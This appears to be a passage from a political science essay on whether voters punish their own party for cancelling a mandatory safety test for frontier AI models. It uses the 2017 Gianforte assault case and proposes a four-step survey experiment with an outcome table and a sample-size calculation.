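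On the eve of Montana's 2017 special election for the U.S. House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who had repeatedly asked him about health care. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning. But many Montanans had already voted absentee, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. For each group, they measured how each precinct's support for the Republican candidate had changed since 2016. Only voters in moderate precincts punished Gianforte by crossing party lines. Those in heavily partisan precincts stayed loyal, and he won by about six points.

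A failed hospital network would do much more harm than an assault on one reporter, so more voters might react to an AI disaster. But it was obvious who had committed the assault. After an AI disaster, voters would have to decide whether the canceled test would have caught the problem. That is a question for experts, and the two parties would probably promote different ones. Visible harm raises *c* only for people who connect it with the loss of the rule. It would be harder to argue that the test would have made no difference if testers had publicly described the danger before a president canceled their program.

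### An experiment to separate persuasion from a trade-off

The experiment proposed earlier would show whether Trump's name changes Republicans' views of a testing plan. It wouldn't show whether voters who stay with their party have stopped caring about a lost safeguard or have decided that other things matter more. A longer experiment could distinguish between these two explanations in four steps.

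1. Ask equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans how much a mandatory safety test for frontier models protects the public. Do this two weeks in advance, so that they are less likely to guess the purpose of the later questions.
2. Describe the same hypothetical change to everyone, in which the government makes the test voluntary. Tell a random third that their own party's leaders made the change, a third that the other party's leaders did, and the rest nothing about party.
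3. Ask what the change allows companies to do, with a small payment for correct answers, and then how much protection the public has lost. The payment discourages people from giving a wrong answer out of loyalty.
4. Ask everyone to choose between a candidate who supports the change and one who would restore the mandatory test. In some pairs, the candidate who supports the change belongs to the respondent's party and the opponent does not. In others, both belong to the respondent's party.

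Pairs of candidates from the same party are the most revealing because party no longer contributes to *a*. A voter with *c* at 3 would stay with her party in a general election if *a* were 4. In a primary between candidates who are otherwise alike, *a* falls to about zero, and she should choose the one who would restore the test. A voter who thinks nothing was lost would have no reason to prefer that candidate.

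| What the own-party cue does | Reported loss of protection | Choice against the other party | Choice within the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves a knowing trade-off in place | Same as without the cue | Stays with own party | Candidate who would restore the test |
| Persuades her that nothing was lost | Lower than without the cue | Stays with own party | No preference, or the candidate who supports the change |
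| Has no effect on a voter who puts oversight first | Same as without the cue | Leaves own party | Candidate who would restore the test |

A candidate who promises to reverse a decision by the party's own leaders may look disloyal, which would add something back to *a*. Some pairs should therefore include a candidate who defies the leaders on an unrelated minor matter, to measure how much disloyalty alone reduces support. Researchers could also ask participants to divide $100 among several organizations, as Wang does. Someone who gives money to a group that tests AI models but votes for the candidate who would stop requiring tests is probably making a trade-off.

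The experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups, when about half of each gives a certain answer, one needs roughly this many people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

Three versions of the story for each of two parties make six groups, which would require about 9,400 people in total. About 2,400 would be enough if the smallest difference worth detecting were 10 points.

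The result would affect how supporters of a testing rule should defend it. If a party cue mainly persuades voters that they have lost nothing, regular public reports of test results could make the loss harder to deny. If voters know what they have lost and stay with the party anyway, more information will change few votes. Supporters would then do better to back primary challengers, or to get leaders of both parties to endorse the rule before either has a reason to cancel it.
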